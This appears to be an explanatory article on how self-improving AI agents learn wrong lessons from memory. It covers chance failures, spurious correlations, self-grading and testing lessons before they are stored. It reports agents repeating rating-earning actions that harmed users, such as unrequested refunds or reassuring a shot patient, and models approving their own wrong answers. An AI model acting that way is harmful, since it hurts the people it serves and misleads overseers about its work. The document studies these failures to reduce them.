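The study used 256 synthetic tasks, such as exporting sales records, each with two interchangeable tools. Nakayashiki built every task so that no single result could change which tool was better. In one task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs (84%) and the worse one in 145 of 240 (60%). One more failure would lower the better tool's rate only to 83.8%.

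The main test had four steps:

1. Write a script of a previous run in which an agent checks the record, picks the better tool and gets a temporary error.
2. Ask a model to write a lesson from this run, using ReasoningBank's instruction for failures with small changes, one of which let it name the tools.
3. Start a fresh session of the same model. Give it the full record of both tools, the result of the previous run and one note from memory.
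4. Ask which tool it would call first in the next run.

In other versions, the better tool succeeded, or the agent picked the worse tool and it failed or succeeded. The note in memory also varied. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers, and Nakayashiki had published the protocol and analysis code before collecting them. The next table shows what happened after the better tool failed by chance.

| Note in memory | Next runs in which the model chose the worse tool |
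|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| A lesson written as if the better tool had succeeded | 0.4% |
| The lesson written from the failure | 11.6% |
| A plain order to use the worse tool | 17.6% |

The lesson contained no new evidence about the tools, since the model already had the record and the information about the failure. If the tools' success rates differed as much as they did in the sample task, choosing the worse tool 11.6% of the time would lower the next run's success rate by nearly three percentage points.

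The lesson had almost no effect by itself. When the model read the same lesson after a reported success, it chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. The lesson's advice may have mattered only after a recent failure, or part of the effect may have come from mentioning the failure twice. Nakayashiki suggests testing a note that repeats the failure without giving any advice.

Some of the switching was also defensible. A tool that has just failed might still be down, even if its long-run record is good. Half of the tasks ruled this out by stating that failures were independent, one-off events. To compare the two halves, Nakayashiki measured how much more often the models chose the worse tool after a failure than after a success, then subtracted the same difference for the irrelevant note. For all tasks together, this gives

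(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points.

The figure was 4.2 points when the record included a statement that failures were independent and 18.1 points when it did not. The 4.2 points are clear errors, but at least some of the 18.1 could be reasonable caution. The two halves used different tasks, so the gap between them does not cleanly measure the statement's effect.

Lucky successes had almost no effect. When the previous run had used the worse tool and happened to succeed, models chose that tool again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. One possible reason is that ReasoningBank instructs models to write recovery procedures after a failure, which implies that something needs fixing. After a lucky success, by contrast, the record still plainly shows that the other tool is better. An agent without such a record might be easier to mislead, but the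 study did not test this.

If real agents have the same asymmetry, they will abandon good tools after bad luck more readily than they adopt bad tools after good luck. They would then collect less evidence about the abandoned tools, as in the hot stove effect.

### Two revised instructions, and large differences between models

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instruction. One added three sentences asking the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it wasn't. The other used the same instruction after successes as after failures, and invited the writer to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure.

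| Model | Original instruction | Judge the decision | Same instruction for both outcomes | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
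| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Both changes helped on average, but neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The second brought a larger reduction, but it changed two things at once, so it is unclear which mattered. All the failures in the study were meaningless, and nobody has tested the revised instructions on failures that show a real problem, such as a broken tool. A writer that has learned to dismiss failures might ignore those.

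The lessons suggest how models went wrong. After one failure, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote, "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)." In another task, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should try the other tool if the first one fails during a run. This is sensible advice, but in the next session the model used it to choose the first tool of a new run. A lesson by Grok 4.7 was titled "Do not pick a tool from long-run averages alone". Nakayashiki selected the Qwen and Grok examples from cases where the model switched tools, so they don't show how common such lessons are.

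Each model read only its own lessons, so a low error rate could mean that the model wrote better lessons or that it read bad ones more sceptically. A model's resistance to direct orders was a poor guide to whether its own lessons would sway it. Kimi K3 never obeyed the planted order to use the worse tool, and Grok 4.7 obeyed it in only 4 of 1,024 answers, yet both switched tools after reading lessons they had written themselves.

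The study tested a single lesson that a model read once before naming a tool. A deployed agent might retrieve several lessons at once and write new ones from the results, which could strengthen the error or correct it.

### Misleading patterns in memory

Chance averages out over enough runs, but a memory full of accurate records can still mislead if the runs have something else in common. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tests agents on three patterns of this kind, here with examples from household tasks:

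- A common cause that the memory records. In tasks that involve cooling something, agents tend to visit the fridge early and also tend to succeed. The correlation between early fridge visits and success was 0.62, and it fell to 0.03 after the researchers accounted for the type of task.
- A common cause that the memory does not record. Well-tuned agents explore a room in a spiral and also succeed more often, so spiral exploration looks like the reason for their success.
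- Selective storage or retrieval, known as collider bias. A memory that favours short runs can make two unrelated causes of a short run look related.

A memory that keeps only short runs can introduce collider bias. Suppose that in 400 runs, half the objects were nearby and half were far away, and agents used an efficient method in half of each group. A run is short if the object was nearby or the method was efficient, so the memory drops the 100 runs with a distant object and an inefficient method. In the runs that remain, agents used an efficient method for all of the distant objects but only half of the nearby ones. An agent reading these runs could wrongly conclude that distant objects make it work efficiently.

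The researchers found 21,972 such false links in four collections of tasks, planted them in agents' memories and asked questions to test whether the agents relied on them. This table covers Qwen3.6-27B on household tasks. A-Mem finds memories by similarity, and AriGraph stores them as a network of linked items.

| | No memory | A-Mem | AriGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary tasks | 51.9% | 76.3% | 86.2% |
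| Relied on a false link: recorded cause | 10.6% | 39.5% | 52.7% |
| Relied on a false link: unrecorded cause | 7.3% | 61.8% | 77.4% |
| Relied on a false link: selective memory | 15.8% | 33.2% | 45.8% |

AriGraph improved accuracy the most and also relied the most on false links. The researchers explain that when a system is good at finding relevant memories, the same process will also find misleading ones.

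The comparison with agents that have no memory exaggerates the danger, though, because those agents never saw the planted records. Some of the test questions also ask for a prediction instead of an action. An agent that doesn't know what kind of task another agent is doing can reasonably treat an early visit to the fridge as evidence that the task will succeed, but it would be a mistake to visit the fridge in order to succeed.

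The paper proposes a correction called CAMEL, which works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that memory systems use to find entries with similar meanings. When the agent stores an entry, CAMEL subtracts from its embedding the average embedding of entries from the same step of the task. This removes much of what the entries share only because the agent was, for example, standing at the fridge. To reduce collider bias, CAMEL keeps or discards entries based on how new they are, regardless of the outcome. When the agent searches its memory, CAMEL identifies directions in which embeddings differ more between steps than within them, and ranks entries higher if they depend less on those directions.

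With the memory system G-Memory and the model Llama 4, CAMEL raised accuracy on household tasks from 83.4% to 91.0%. Reliance on false links fell from 41.9% to 22.9% for recorded causes, from 57.6% to 38.3% for unrecorded causes and from 34.2% to 15.8% for selective memory. These are large drops, but the remaining reliance is still considerable. CAMEL also changes only which memories the agent stores and retrieves, so a lesson based on a chance failure is as misleading as before if the agent retrieves it.

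### Refunds that earn good ratings

An agent's memory can also be right about cause and effect and still lead it to act badly. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service agent that learns from experience that refunds bring good feedback, and starts offering them to people who haven't asked. The refunds may well have caused the good ratings, in which case the fault lies in what the system counts as success, as with Composer's unnecessary questions.

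The researchers wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent received a history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated actions that had earned good ratings, even though doing so harmed the user or the company. In one case, a user had been shot, and the medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The researchers designed the histories to be tempting, so this rate is not an estimate of how often the problem occurs in practice.

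### Agents that grade their own work

Many agents have no customer rating or automatic check to learn from, so they or a similar model must judge whether a run succeeded. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) asked three models factual questions and had them grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4-mini 54% and GPT-5.4 41%. The method for establishing the true answers varied between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

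The errors can build up because an agent treats a highly rated memory as an example to follow. Let e be the share of tasks that the agent gets wrong, l the share of wrong answers it approves and s the share of right answers it approves. The share of approved memories that are wrong is then

e × l / (e × l + (1 − e) × s).

Suppose the agent gets 40% of tasks wrong and approves 31% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. About 19% of its approved memories will be wrong. In a test on writing database queries, Asadolahi and colleagues estimated that the error rate rose by about 0.38 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in the share of trusted memories that were wrong. At that rate, the loop in the example would settle at an error rate of nearly 50%, with about 25% of approved memories wrong.

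Using a stronger judge helped little. The correlation between Haiku's stored grades and the truth was initially 0.22. Correcting the grades with GPT-5.4 raised it to 0.32, and averaging three judges raised it to only 0.27. The judges tended to make the same mistakes as the original model and as one another. When all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Checking the grades against retrieved outside evidence raised the correlation to 0.81, compared with 0.97 when using the true answers.

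Self-graded memory can still be better than none. On the database queries, accuracy was 52.4% for an agent without memory and 54.0% for one with self-graded memory. The researchers then added a detector that, without access to the right answers, flagged suspicious memories, and they lowered the grades of those memories. About 90% of the flagged memories were wrong, and accuracy rose to 56.9%.

### Testing a lesson before storing it

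Even an accurate grade on the original run does not show whether the lesson drawn from it will help on other tasks. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats each lesson as a hypothesis. The lesson must specify when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect and how to check for it. The agent then tries a set of tasks with and without the lesson. By default, the set has eight new tasks on which the lesson should help, 16 designed to expose harm from applying it too broadly, and 16 that the agent could already solve.

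The system stores the lesson only if it raises the average score on the first group by at least three percentage points and does almost no harm on the others. If the lesson helps but fails in an identifiable kind of situation, the agent may narrow it once and test it again. In an earlier experiment, Tang and colleagues found that broad, vague lessons did the most harm.

In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons and rejected 101 others that had passed the usefulness test. On tasks designed to expose harm, those 101 lessons failed 22.8% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the stored ones. A system that tested only for usefulness would have kept nearly as many harmful or overly broad lessons as sound ones.

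When the test left out the 16 tasks designed to expose harm, the share of stored lessons that turned out to be harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, and success on web-browsing tasks fell from 39.8% to 37.4%. Replacing the automatic checks with a language model's judgement lowered that success rate further, to 36.7%.

The method needs tasks with reliable automatic checks. It also needs many runs, since testing one lesson on 40 tasks, with and without the lesson, takes at least 80. An agent can propose up to three lessons after every task, and testing all three would take at least 240 runs. Reusing results from earlier runs without the lesson could reduce this number.

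### Repeated runs on other tasks

Retrying the task that produced a lesson is the easiest way to test the lesson, but it is misleading. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 60% of the time. If it fails by chance and writes a useless lesson, it still has a 60% chance of succeeding on the next attempt, so most useless lessons will appear to have fixed the problem. *Learning on the Job* avoided this error by also giving an agent without memory four attempts at each task, but it did not test the lessons on new kinds of task.

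A sound test of a lesson compares repeated runs with and without it, on tasks other than the one it came from. The model, the tools and everything else in memory should stay the same. Some of the new tasks should resemble the original only superficially, because a lesson is most likely to do harm on those. If the agent rewrites the lesson after seeing the results, the final test should use fresh tasks.

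One run per task is rarely enough to tell whether a lesson helps. If an agent has an even chance of success on each of eight tasks and tries each one once with a useless lesson and once without it, the lesson will seem to help about 40% of the time. A small test can also miss a harmful lesson. One that causes a failure on 10% of tasks has an 18.5% chance of causing none in a test of 16 tasks. Nakayashiki cites work by Ye and colleagues, who reran two self-improving agents with the tasks in shuffled order and found that the results varied widely.

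A convincing test of a lesson can therefore require many runs. If a lesson raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, it takes about 385 runs with the lesson and 385 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Few lessons would justify that many runs individually, but developers could test related lessons as a group if they accept that a few bad ones could go unnoticed.

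A deployed agent could also gather this evidence during its ordinary work. Each time it retrieves a lesson, it could leave the lesson out with a 20% probability and record whether it did. Detecting the same improvement would take about 1,200 retrievals, including about 240 without the lesson. The agent would still need a customer, a test or some other outside check to judge the results, because an agent that grades its own work may approve the same mistakes with and without the lesson.
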